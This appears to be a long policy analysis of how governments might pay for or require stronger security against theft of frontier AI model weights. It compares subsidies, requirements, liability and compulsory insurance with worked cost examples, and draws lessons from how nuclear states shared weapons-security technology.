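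Staff vetting has similar limits. Ordinary employers check criminal records and past jobs. A government security clearance also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and social media activity, and may include a polygraph test. As reasons for concern, Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean agents who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer whom a US court convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. A deeper check would probably have exposed some of the false identities. It is less clear that it would have stopped the engineer. Someone can pass a check honestly and turn to theft years later, which is a reason to repeat checks, as the agenda recommends.

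Full clearances are slow and strict rules may put off talented researchers, so a government could use only parts of the vetting process, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. But staff without clearances can't read classified threat reports, so the government would have to write unclassified versions.

### The sprint towards SL5

Nevo's 2025 proposal combines most of these forms in one American programme. Two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would coordinate it over two to three years. Nevo says each measure would be worth taking even if the government never set up the whole programme.

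| Area | Main tasks | Agencies that Nevo names |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that developers rely on, rewrite insecure parts, and prove that critical programs behave as intended | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Move government anti-tamper technology into commercial products, fund new designs, and trace where components come from | NSF, DARPA, CISA or CAISI, the Small Business Administration, the Commerce Department |
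| People | Screen staff, control access to weights and insights, and protect staff from threats | CISA, CAISI, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build prototypes, then build full-scale secure data centres | The Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce departments, CAISI |
| Operations across all assets | Attack the defences in exercises, and collect and share intelligence | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

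CISA is the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models and works on standards for them.

Much of the software work would extend existing programmes. A large technology company may depend on billions of lines of code, far too many to check by hand. DARPA's TRACTOR project already aims to translate programs from C, an old and error-prone language, into Rust, which rules out many common security flaws. Nevo wants DARPA to build on this and to develop mathematical proof techniques that companies can use without experts in such proofs.

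For hardware, the government would release or license some of the technology it uses to protect its own equipment from tampering. Small-business research programmes could pay firms to adapt it for sale. This may be one of the cheaper items in the plan because the public has already paid for the original research. However, releasing the technology could help an enemy study the equipment it protects. Research money would support new designs at least until engineers have tested the parts in realistic conditions. Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the national oil reserve.

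Every quarter, government teams would test the developer's defences with a combination of hacking, physical break-ins and deception. They would sometimes start with a real employee's login to see whether the defences could stop a dishonest insider. The developer would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

Full-scale SL5 data centres are by far the most expensive item, and Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposes using the president's emergency powers to speed up the construction of secure AI data centres for the Defense Department. Faster permits would help any such project, but a data centre for the military's own use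 wouldn't protect copies of a model elsewhere.

A developer might hesitate to keep its main model in a government building, where officials decide who may enter. It might also worry that rivals in the same facility could learn about its work. Such a site would probably be better suited to a model the government urgently wanted to protect than to everyday research.

**Nevo's plan would make SL5 possible without requiring anyone to adopt it.** The government would pay to develop the tools now. Developers could adopt them voluntarily, or the government could later require their use or offer incentives if models became important enough to national security. Nevo argues that having the tools available wouldn't in itself slow AI progress.

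A government might sensibly pay for designs and prototypes now and build full-scale facilities only if it needs them. Suppose, for illustration, that the designs and prototypes cost $1 billion, the facilities cost $30 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the country will need them. Building everything now costs $31 billion, while waiting costs $7 billion on average. Waiting saves $24 billion on average, but if the country does need the facilities, models are less protected while the facilities are being built. Building everything now would be better only if that delay would do more than $120 billion of harm.

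This reasoning supports paying early for research with long lead times more than it supports building all the facilities before anyone knows whether they are needed. The government would still need a way to get developers to install the finished tools.

### How two groups of experts ranked the options

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues compared a long list of possible security projects. The researchers interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up an initial list of 60 projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many similar efforts already existed. The formula was

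cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among a new project and those already under way. Effort includes organisational difficulty as well as money, so the scores don't measure how much security a dollar would buy.

Public-private partnerships for large security investments ranked sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Their cost-effectiveness score was 0.17, compared with 2.29 for an open library of security tools and guidance, although the library scored less than a quarter as high for importance. A government with a small budget could reasonably start with the library. But the library wouldn't stop a state attacker, and the comparison is little help in deciding how to spend another billion dollars.

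The partnerships' sixth place is also sensitive to individual ratings. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the five grades to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If one participant who gave the partnerships a 5 had given them a 4, their average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points, enough to push them out of the top ten. On the original scale, however, participants disagreed less about partnerships than about the average project.

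Workshop participants chose and ranked the priorities, and experts then wrote the case for each. Those who wrote the case for the partnerships relied on the externality argument and added that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last. They therefore want governments to share the cost, guarantee purchases or provide shared infrastructure. They also want funding that lasts beyond a change of government, and note that public-private contracts often run for more than 20 years. A contract that long could work for a secure building, but AI hardware changes too quickly for one.

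The declared commercial interests are relevant to some of the results. Two authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Protocols for auditing AI companies scored second-highest for cost-effectiveness and specifications for top-tier security testing scored third-highest, and Irregular sells both kinds of service. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for supervising AI agents, which has its own chapter in the agenda. RAND asked the paper's reviewers to check whether the method favoured these interests. Nevo is also a senior author, so the agenda's support for public investment in SL5 isn't independent of the sprint proposal.

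O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ran a separate exercise that comes closer to pricing the work. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew. For each, they said how far they agreed with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
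- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Each area's "promise" was its average score for importance multiplied by its average score for tractability. Tests for dangerous abilities did well. Those related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for example, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability. Several areas of security engineering scored just as high for importance but much lower for tractability.

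| Area | Importance | Tractability at $10 million | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |

Very few people gave ratings, though for access control the gap is so wide that none of the four raters could have closed it alone by changing an answer. The respondents were also mostly specialists in machine learning or computer science, and only one came from government.

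O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. That is plausible, but respondents didn't say what $100 million would achieve. A low score could also mean that something other than research is the obstacle. For example, companies can already buy good access controls, and funding university research wouldn't get developers to install them. In that case, a tax credit or a purchase commitment might work better than a larger grant.

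The survey also didn't ask which areas were neglected. O'Brien and colleagues describe tests for dangerous abilities as underfunded relative to their importance, but this is their interpretation. They base it partly on written comments, in which five respondents named a lack of funding for top researchers as the main obstacle.

Both exercises suggest that the hardware and engineering work needed for the higher security levels is important and difficult. Confidential computing ranked high for importance in the 2026 agenda but had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20 projects for which the paper gives full figures. Small grants look better suited to tests, guidance and early research than to new secure hardware.

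### What governments already support

Government work on "AI security" can mean testing what developers' models can do, using AI to defend other organisations, or protecting developers from theft and sabotage, but only the last makes a frontier model harder to steal.

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security asks developers to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Submission is voluntary. President Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day review after technology executives objected that it would slow American companies in competition with China. The order also tells CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get advanced security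 tools, according to an opinion column in Townhall, *Winning in AI Starts With Protecting America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

These measures can still affect how much a developer should spend on security. A test may show that a model is dangerous enough to need a higher security level. Better defences at hospitals and banks reduce the harm that a thief could do with a stolen model. In the Gordon–Loeb example, halving the harm to outsiders would lower the best level of security spending from $250 million to about $174 million, which is still more than three times what the developer would choose.

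Some American programmes help protect developers. CISA has held exercises on AI-related cyberattacks through a partnership with companies, and the NSA has an AI Security Center. NIST is drafting guidance on AI data centres. DARPA's work on safer code isn't specific to AI companies but could benefit them. These programmes provide practice, advice and research, but developers pay for their own installations. The Energy Department's national laboratories also work with AI companies. Gekker and colleagues describe the early partnerships as focused on scientific research, but think the laboratories' secure facilities could later protect frontier models.

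Other public work with developers is mostly testing. The US National Nuclear Security Administration checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. O'Brien and colleagues list Britain's AI Security Institute among the few outside bodies that study how to test models for dangerous abilities. CAISI does similar work in the United States, and CSET credited it in 2025 with some success despite a low budget. Funding these bodies supports AI security in the broad sense, but it doesn't pay for a developer's defences against theft.

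Military purchases could have a more direct effect. A second directive from June 2026 is meant to supply American forces and intelligence agencies with advanced, secure AI systems. If officials required sellers to protect their models' weights, the directive could work like the purchase commitments that Gekker and colleagues propose. The Trump administration has also discussed taking shares in AI companies. As a shareholder, the government would bear part of a developer's losses from a theft, but buying existing shares wouldn't give the developer any money for security.

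Advocates have proposed $40 million a year for the research fellowship and $20 billion for a single programme of secure data centres, which is 500 times the fellowship's annual cost. The smaller sum could pay for published research, but not for installing what the research produces.

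## Subsidy compared with requirements, liability and insurance

A government that wants a developer to spend more on security can subsidize the developer, order it to spend more, make it compensate the victims of a breach, or require it to carry insurance. All four can lead to the same level of security, but they divide the cost differently.

### Who pays in the worked example

In the Gordon–Loeb example, a developer spends $50 million on security although $250 million would be best for society. Counting its own expected losses, it bears $150 million at the lower level and about $283 million at the higher one. It will choose the higher level voluntarily only if someone pays it at least the difference:

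283 − 150 = $133 million

A government could offer that sum on condition that the developer spends the full $250 million.

With a matching grant, the government instead repays a fixed share of whatever the developer spends. When the developer is spending $250 million, the last dollar prevents only about 11 cents of the developer's own expected loss, so the developer will spend it only if the government repays the other 89 cents. Because the share is fixed, the government must also repay 89% of every earlier dollar, for a total of $222 million.

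The table compares these payments with a requirement to spend $250 million and with a law that makes the developer compensate everyone harmed by a breach. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Government pays | Developer bears | Others' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 150 | 800 | 950 |
| Payment conditional on $250 million | 133 | 150 | 267 | 550 |
| Matching grant of 89% | 222 | 61 | 267 | 550 |
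| Requirement | Enforcement only | 283 | 267 | 550 plus enforcement |
| Full liability | Courts only | 550 | 0 after compensation | 550 plus court costs |

The matching grant leaves the developer $89 million better off than with no policy. The government didn't need to spend that money, since the developer would also have accepted the conditional payment.

The table leaves out the harm that taxes do by discouraging work and investment. If each dollar of tax does 20 cents of such harm, the matching grant costs society another $44 million and the conditional payment another $27 million. The table also leaves out the cost of checking that the money bought real protection, and the possibility that a developer facing a bill of $283 million or more will move abroad or stop building frontier models.

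The government also has to know that $250 million is the right amount. In this example, any requirement between $50 million and $850 million leaves society better off than no policy, so the government could be badly wrong and still do some good. But at the top of that range, the developer would bear $861 million in costs and nobody would gain much.

**A requirement has a clearer advantage when the problem is competition.** In the earlier example of two companies, each would gain $60 million if both delayed a release to improve security, but each does $140 million better by releasing at once, whatever the other does. A government would have to offer each company at least $140 million to delay, or $280 million in all. If it required both to wait, it would pay only for enforcement, and both companies would be better off. This works only if the rule covers every serious rival, and an American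 law wouldn't slow down a Chinese developer.

### Security rules in other high-risk industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at how American security rules work in other industries and drew on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It found that regulators and industry bodies had usually acted because they thought market forces wouldn't produce enough protection.

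| Regime | Who has to comply | What makes them comply |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical facilities (CFATS) | Sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals | Officials review each site's security plan and can demand changes; their legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP) | Companies that generate and transmit bulk power | Penalties, since a law of 2005 |
| Nuclear power | Plant operators | Fines, public notices and loss of the operating licence |
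| Classified work (NISP) | Contractors that handle government secrets | Loss of clearance; prison for deliberate mishandling |
| Defence contracts (DFARS) | Contractors with sensitive defence information | Access to contracts |
| Government cloud services (FedRAMP) | Cloud companies that serve federal agencies | Loss of authorisation |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Hospitals, insurers and similar organisations | Fines, prison in the worst cases, and a public list of large breaches |
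| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | Shops, banks and payment processors | Certification under the industry's own standard |

In practice regulators seldom punish. They usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem and keep penalties for serious or repeated failures.

The history of the electricity rules closely resembles the two-company example and shows that an industry can want a rule that none of its members would follow alone. A blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States. Electricity companies responded by setting up a body with voluntary standards, but some didn't fully follow them. The industry's own body eventually asked for the power to penalise its members, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

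Enforcement of security requirements can be weak. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was only 60 at one point. The US Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own security. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor login, a measure that RAND expects even at SL1. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Frontier developers should be easier to supervise because there are few enough for a regulator to inspect every one.

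From these cases Mitch and colleagues derived four models for AI.

| Model | Who takes part | Incentives and penalties | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Fines, suspension of training, public naming | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Access to federal business, which the government can withdraw | Medium | Medium |
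| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Reputation; loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that want the help | Shared intelligence, staff vetting and security testing; no penalties | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements. Companies publish so little about their security that the study could not draw a firm conclusion about which existing regime protects best. The study also included few current employees of AI companies. Nevo, who proposed the sprint towards SL5, gave strategic advice on the study.

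The fines suggested for the government-enforced model may be too small. A developer that repeatedly failed to install core protections would pay between $500,000 and $10 million. In the worked example, ignoring the requirement would save it $133 million, so paying the fine would be cheaper. Critical violations would cost $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day, which would exceed $133 million after 25 days. But the study also suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. With that cap, a developer with revenue below about $6.7 billion would always owe less than it saved. The power to suspend training would probably worry developers more than any of these fines.

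Even under this model, the target would generally be SL3 and SL4. A regulator can require a developer to install protections that exist, but it can't achieve SL5 this way because some of the protections SL5 needs haven't been invented.

### Paying for research and paying for guards

The case for subsidy is strongest for research that every developer could use, since each may wait for another to pay for it. A rule requiring each developer to spend a certain amount on research would probably lead them to duplicate each other's work and keep the results secret. A government that funds the research can insist on publication, and once the research has produced a design, a regulator can require developers to use it.

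The case for subsidizing a company's own guards and locks is much weaker. These measures protect outsiders, but a requirement can provide the same protection without public money. A requirement also puts the cost of security into the price of AI, so users pay for it, while a subsidy shifts part of that cost to taxpayers and makes the product look cheaper than it is.

It is harder to say who should pay for protection against foreign states. A shop pays for its own locks, but nobody expects it to pay for defence against an army. An SL5 attacker may have a thousand people and $1 billion. But a developer creates the danger by building the model, much as a chemical company does by storing a toxic gas. It seems reasonable for the government to provide what only a state has, such as intelligence about foreign spies, and for the developer to pay for its own buildings and staff.

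### Objections to subsidy

Mitch and colleagues note the argument that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to improve security without government help. That is a good reason to require ordinary protections rather than subsidize them. But it is a poor objection to government funding for research, because a developer's wealth doesn't change what a project is worth to it. A developer that would gain $100 million from a project that costs $300 million has no commercial reason to fund it alone.

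Public money may also replace private money. Economists call the share of subsidised work that wouldn't otherwise have happened additionality. If the government gave the developer in the example $133 million with no conditions, another dollar of security would be worth no more to the developer than before. It would keep the grant and go on spending $50 million on security, so additionality would be zero. If the developer had to spend $250 million on security to receive the same sum, the government would get $200 million of extra security spending at a cost of 67 cents per extra dollar, compared with $1.11 under the matching grant.

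The condition matters more than the size of the payment, but setting it fairly requires information the developer controls. If the developer convinced officials that a breach would cost it $500 million rather than $2 billion, it would appear to need $208 million instead of $133 million. A developer that expects a subsidy next year may also delay work it would otherwise have paid for this year.

When funding research, officials could favour projects that developers have had a chance to fund and have turned down. A refusal doesn't prove that the project needs public money, since a company may refuse in the hope of getting it. If the developer would have done the research anyway but kept it secret, publishing the results at least limits the waste, because every other company can use the design.

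Support may also favour established companies, because a tax credit gives the most money to whoever spends the most. Requirements can favour them too. Many small American businesses, particularly those with fewer than 50 employees, say the security rules for defence and classified work make it hard for them to enter the market. A fixed cost of $250 million is 25% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year, but 0.5% for one that earns $50 billion. A government could require every frontier developer to reach the same level of security and subsidise only those that would struggle to pay. The money would then go mainly to smaller companies, which may also be the easiest targets.

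Subsidy could give a government too much influence over AI companies. If the government pays $222 million of a company's $250 million security budget, officials could hint that next year's money depends on something unrelated, such as how the company's model answers political questions. Developers can also influence officials who rely on them for expertise, and the government may end up paying for what the developers wanted to buy anyway. This is one form of capture, in which an industry comes to control the public body that deals with it. The electricity industry wrote its own cybersecurity standards, and a later government review found that they didn't fully cover recognised good practice.

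Regulation has both problems too. In the government-enforced model, the president would appoint the board that oversees major decisions, and the agency could halt a company's training. Fixed conditions and published decisions would make pressure easier to spot whichever instrument a government uses. Research grants to universities and suppliers are probably the least risky form of support in this respect, because withdrawing them does little direct harm to a developer.

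### A model of safety spending

Tsoy's model of safety investment shows how the effects of rules and subsidies might spread through a market. In it, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency, not the supplier, bears the cost. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then decide how much safety work to add before competing for customers.

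A safer model is worth more to the businesses, so the supplier can charge them more. But the supplier captures only part of their gain in the negotiations, so it may invest too little in safety. The businesses would sometimes be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but each negotiates alone.

When the businesses compete, one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But fiercer competition also reduces profits, which can lower the total that the businesses and the supplier invest.

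Tsoy compares three ways for a government to raise safety investment:

- **Audits** that enforce a minimum level can raise investment without large public spending. If the minimum is too strict, businesses may stop using the model, or the supplier may leave the market.
- **Fines** for accidents also raise investment and reduce profits.
- **Subsidies** raise both investment and profits, but someone has to fund them. The government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

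Suppose the businesses want 100 units of protection and the supplier provides 30, so they add 70 themselves. If an audit forces the supplier to provide 50, they add only 50 and the total stays at 100. The audit makes them safer only if it pushes the supplier above 100. Likewise, a subsidy to the supplier may only replace protection the businesses were already adding. A subsidy to the businesses raises the total while they are still adding protection. Once they add nothing, the government would have to subsidise the supplier instead.

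The model concerns accidents rather than theft, but its formula for the cost of accidents has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for the risk of a breach. Its comparison of audits, fines and subsidies applies fairly well to theft, since it depends mostly on who pays. Its finding about competition doesn't apply to the theft of an AI system's weights, because customers have little reason to pay the supplier to prevent it. A travel agency, for example, loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it may not notice when a spy copies the chatbot's weights. The finding applies better to measures that protect the agency's own data.

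The model also has only one supplier, so it can't describe a race between frontier developers. It assumes perfect enforcement, which is hard to believe given the audits of defence contractors, and it leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When liability fails

If the law makes a developer pay for all the harm a breach causes, the developer has a reason to work out the right amount to spend on security, and the government doesn't have to know that the amount is $250 million. This is liability's main advantage over a requirement, but it depends on the developer being able to pay for the harm.

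Suppose the developer in the example is worth only $5 billion. A breach would cause $18 billion of harm, but the company can't lose more than it has, so it would spend about $108 million on security, less than half of what is best for society. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage, where compulsory insurance has helped.

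To see whether this applies to AI companies, Trout asked which of them could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that many startups probably couldn't. This assessment is out of date for at least one company, because Anthropic's 2026 valuation is roughly 16 times Trout's figure of about $60 billion.

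Even in 2025, Trout thought being judgment-proof was a smaller problem for the industry than the race for customers. A startup spending its investors' money quickly may go bankrupt within a year or two if it falls behind. A lawsuit over a rare disaster is a more distant threat, so the startup may neglect it even if it could afford the damages. Companies may also expect the government to rescue them or compensate the victims after a large enough disaster.

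Liability is also hard to apply to thefts because victims may never learn where the stolen model came from. If victims could trace only one breach in ten, even a very rich developer would expect to pay only a tenth of the harm to others and would spend about $84 million on security. Courts could in principle make up for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but the developer would then owe $160 billion after a single breach, which few companies could pay. A requirement avoids this problem because an inspector can check a developer's security before a theft happens.

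### How compulsory insurance could fund shared research

Insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a regular payment. In the example, a breach would cost outsiders $16 billion. An insurer charging only enough to cover its expected costs would set the premium at about $800 million if the developer spent $50 million on security, and about $267 million if it spent $250 million. The extra $200 million in security spending would save the developer about $533 million in premiums. Premiums would make a company take the full harm into account in advance, even if a breach would bankrupt it.

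This works only if the insurer can tell how good the security is. If it charged every developer the same premium, the saving would disappear and the developer would go back to spending $50 million. Insurance can even weaken security, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

A company that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to buy insurance, so the government would have to make it compulsory. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders). Trout would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would in effect be insuring itself.

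**A compulsory mutual could also pay for security research that no single developer would fund.** In the earlier example, a $300 million project was worth $100 million to each of five developers, but each would rather let the other four pay. If all five had to belong to the mutual, none could use the results without paying. The mutual could collect $60 million from each in premiums, leaving each $40 million better off. If it expected the project to reduce claims, it would have its own reason to fund it, regardless of which developer gained the most customers.

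American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout says such cooperation is unusual among insurers, which is one reason to prefer a single mutual.

American nuclear power companies came closer to the arrangement Trout has in mind. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they realised that one company's failure could ruin the reputation of all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practice. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to the institute's members and uses the inspections to help set premiums. But the regulator's power to revoke licences backs this system. The companies also had liability insurance from a different insurer when the accident happened, so insurance alone didn't prevent it.

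Insurance may not cover attacks by states. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, and an insurer might argue that sabotage by a foreign intelligence agency is one. A compulsory policy would have to cover such attacks explicitly, or it would leave out the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

A mutual insurer also wouldn't pay for every kind of research. Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their policyholders' current products, and thinks public grants are still essential. A mutual might pay to test a better way to limit outgoing data, which could reduce claims within a year or two, but it would have much less reason to pay for a new kind of secure chip that no developer could install for a decade.

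## How nuclear states helped one another secure their weapons and materials

Governments have paid for security at nuclear sites in countries they didn't trust. If a thief had stolen uranium from a Russian institute in 1993, a bomb made from it could have gone off in New York, so the United States had a reason to help pay for the institute's security. Weak security could have harmed outsiders, as it may with a stolen AI model, but in this case the outsiders lived in another country.

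Stealing a small fraction of Russia's nuclear material could have been enough to make a bomb. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), an audit by the agency that examines federal programmes for the US Congress, cites an estimate that Russia held at least 617,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kilograms of plutonium, the two main materials for nuclear weapons. A bomb may need only 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. If all the uranium was weapon-grade, the two stocks were enough for roughly 40,000 bombs, and a thief needed about one part in 25,000 of the uranium to make one.

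### Accidents, unauthorised use and theft

One state can help another with three different dangers.

| Danger | Typical protection | What the helper has to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| A warhead explodes by accident | Explosives that resist fire and impact; circuits that block stray current | The inside of the warhead |
| Someone fires a warhead without orders | A lock that needs a code | The lock, and often the inside of the warhead |
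| Someone steals a warhead or nuclear material | Fences, guards, seals, accurate records | The building and its routines |

Protection against accidents begins with the design of the warhead. In a common design, ordinary explosives surround a nuclear core and must go off at many points at once to squeeze it. American designers follow a rule called one-point safety, which requires that if a crash or a bullet sets off the explosives at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

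A permissive action link (PAL) guards against unauthorised use by preventing a warhead from arming until someone enters a code. Some of the first American versions, from the early 1960s, were simple combination locks. In later ones, a coded switch inside the warhead interrupts the arming circuit, and repeated wrong codes disable the weapon. The soldiers guarding the weapon receive the code only with the order to fire. The lock must also open reliably when that order comes, and a military that doubts this is unlikely to install it.

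A permissive action link (a coded lock on a warhead) would hinder a thief who wanted to fire a stolen warhead, but the thief could still take it apart and use its uranium or plutonium, so only protection against theft secures a stockpile in the strict sense. Scholars have mostly debated whether states share safety devices and locks, while the largest American aid programmes paid for dismantling weapons and preventing theft.

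### Four decisions about sharing

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in which the United States could have shared nuclear safety and security technology with a rival or a country it distrusted.

| Country | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld |
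| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration was fitting coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) to American weapons in Europe. It wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons too, since a disobedient Soviet officer could also start a war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. Soviet engineers could use the basic idea, that a weapon could stay locked until a distant authority released a code, without seeing a drawing. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed to them.

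Chinese weapons scientists asked in the 1990s for help with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining modern locks would reveal too much about American warheads. American laboratories still taught Chinese colleagues how to keep track of nuclear material during the same decade.

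Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. They considered sharing PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, but decided against it. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors and training. Most of that equipment helps protect a site and reveals little about a warhead.

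The United States went further with Russia. An agreement in December 1994 allowed the two countries to exchange unclassified technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Their scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear materials, among other subjects. They agreed in advance what they could discuss and concentrated on methods and general techniques rather than particular designs.

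The United States also helped two allies. A 1958 agreement with Britain allowed the two governments to exchange warhead designs, so Britain could also learn about the warheads' safety features. Britain had access to PAL technology for decades but decided it didn't need PALs on its own air-dropped bombs. Until Britain retired the last of these bombs in 1998, crews armed them with a key much like one for a bicycle lock.

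From the early 1970s, the United States helped France through an unusual method called negative guidance. French scientists described their plans, and American scientists indicated whether the French were on the right track. This limited what the Americans had to disclose, but the two sides had to meet and talk.

### Why Russia received what China did not

Ding explains the decisions by how complex the technology was and how well the engineers knew each other. In steps, the argument is:

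1. A complex safety device or lock is part of the warhead, so explaining it can reveal how the warhead works.
2. Some of the skill needed to fit and test it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together.
3. Regular contact lets engineers pass on that skill, and teaches them which subjects they can discuss without giving away secrets.
4. States therefore share complex technology only if their engineers already have regular contact.

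A speech can convey a basic idea, so the Soviet Union could benefit from American help in 1962 without contact between the two countries' weapons experts. By 1994, Russia had that contact. American and Soviet teams had measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories had exchanged visits in 1992. Pakistan had no comparable contact with American experts.

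The theory is harder to apply to China. Chinese scientists also worked with American laboratories, starting in the mid-1990s, but the United States still withheld the locks. This is consistent with the theory, in which contact is necessary but not sufficient. The Chinese exchanges also lasted only about five years, whereas American and Soviet engineers had known each other for six years before the 1994 agreement. But unless the depth of contact can be measured before the decision, one could explain any refusal by saying that the contact wasn't deep enough.

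The second step may also be too strong. According to the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, a weapons programme that lacks tacit knowledge will probably continue, but it is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. If the same is true of locks, written instructions could still be worth sending. Pakistan says it later developed its own locks. But the recipient would learn by trial and error, and few generals would accept a lock they only half understood on a weapon they might have to use.

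Another possible explanation is that politicians avoid helping a rival when voters and opponents would punish them for it. This fits China, where relations were poor after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and a spying scandal broke out ten years later. It also fits Russia, since helping it became much easier to defend after the Soviet Union collapsed. It fits 1962 less well, because the Cold War was then at its most dangerous, though a speech about locks is much less politically risky than years of visits to weapons laboratories. Complex help usually carries more political risk than simple help, so four cases can't easily separate the political explanation from the technical one.

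A third account stresses proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons or the skills to build them. Teaching a country to lock its warheads might also help it improve them, and helping a newcomer could look like a reward for building them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping any country outside the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is outside that group, so officials had both legal and strategic reasons to hesitate. China is one of the five, and the worry there was about losing American secrets. Russia already had thousands of advanced warheads and probably had the least to gain from American designs.

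Another worry is that safer weapons would invite riskier deployment. A government that fears accidents may store its warheads apart from its missiles, but if it trusts its new locks, it might put the two together and spread them among more bases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that separate storage without locks carries a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of unauthorised use, that keeping weapons assembled raises the risk tenfold, and that locks cut either risk by four-fifths. A government that added locks and then assembled its weapons would double its annual risk to 2 in 10,000.

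| | Without locks | With locks |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons stored in parts** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| **Weapons kept assembled** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

If the government assembles its weapons because it has the locks, the risk doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. But if it was going to assemble them anyway, the locks cut the risk by 80%. A country deciding whether to help therefore has to judge what the other government will do without help, and Pakistan kept its plans closely guarded.

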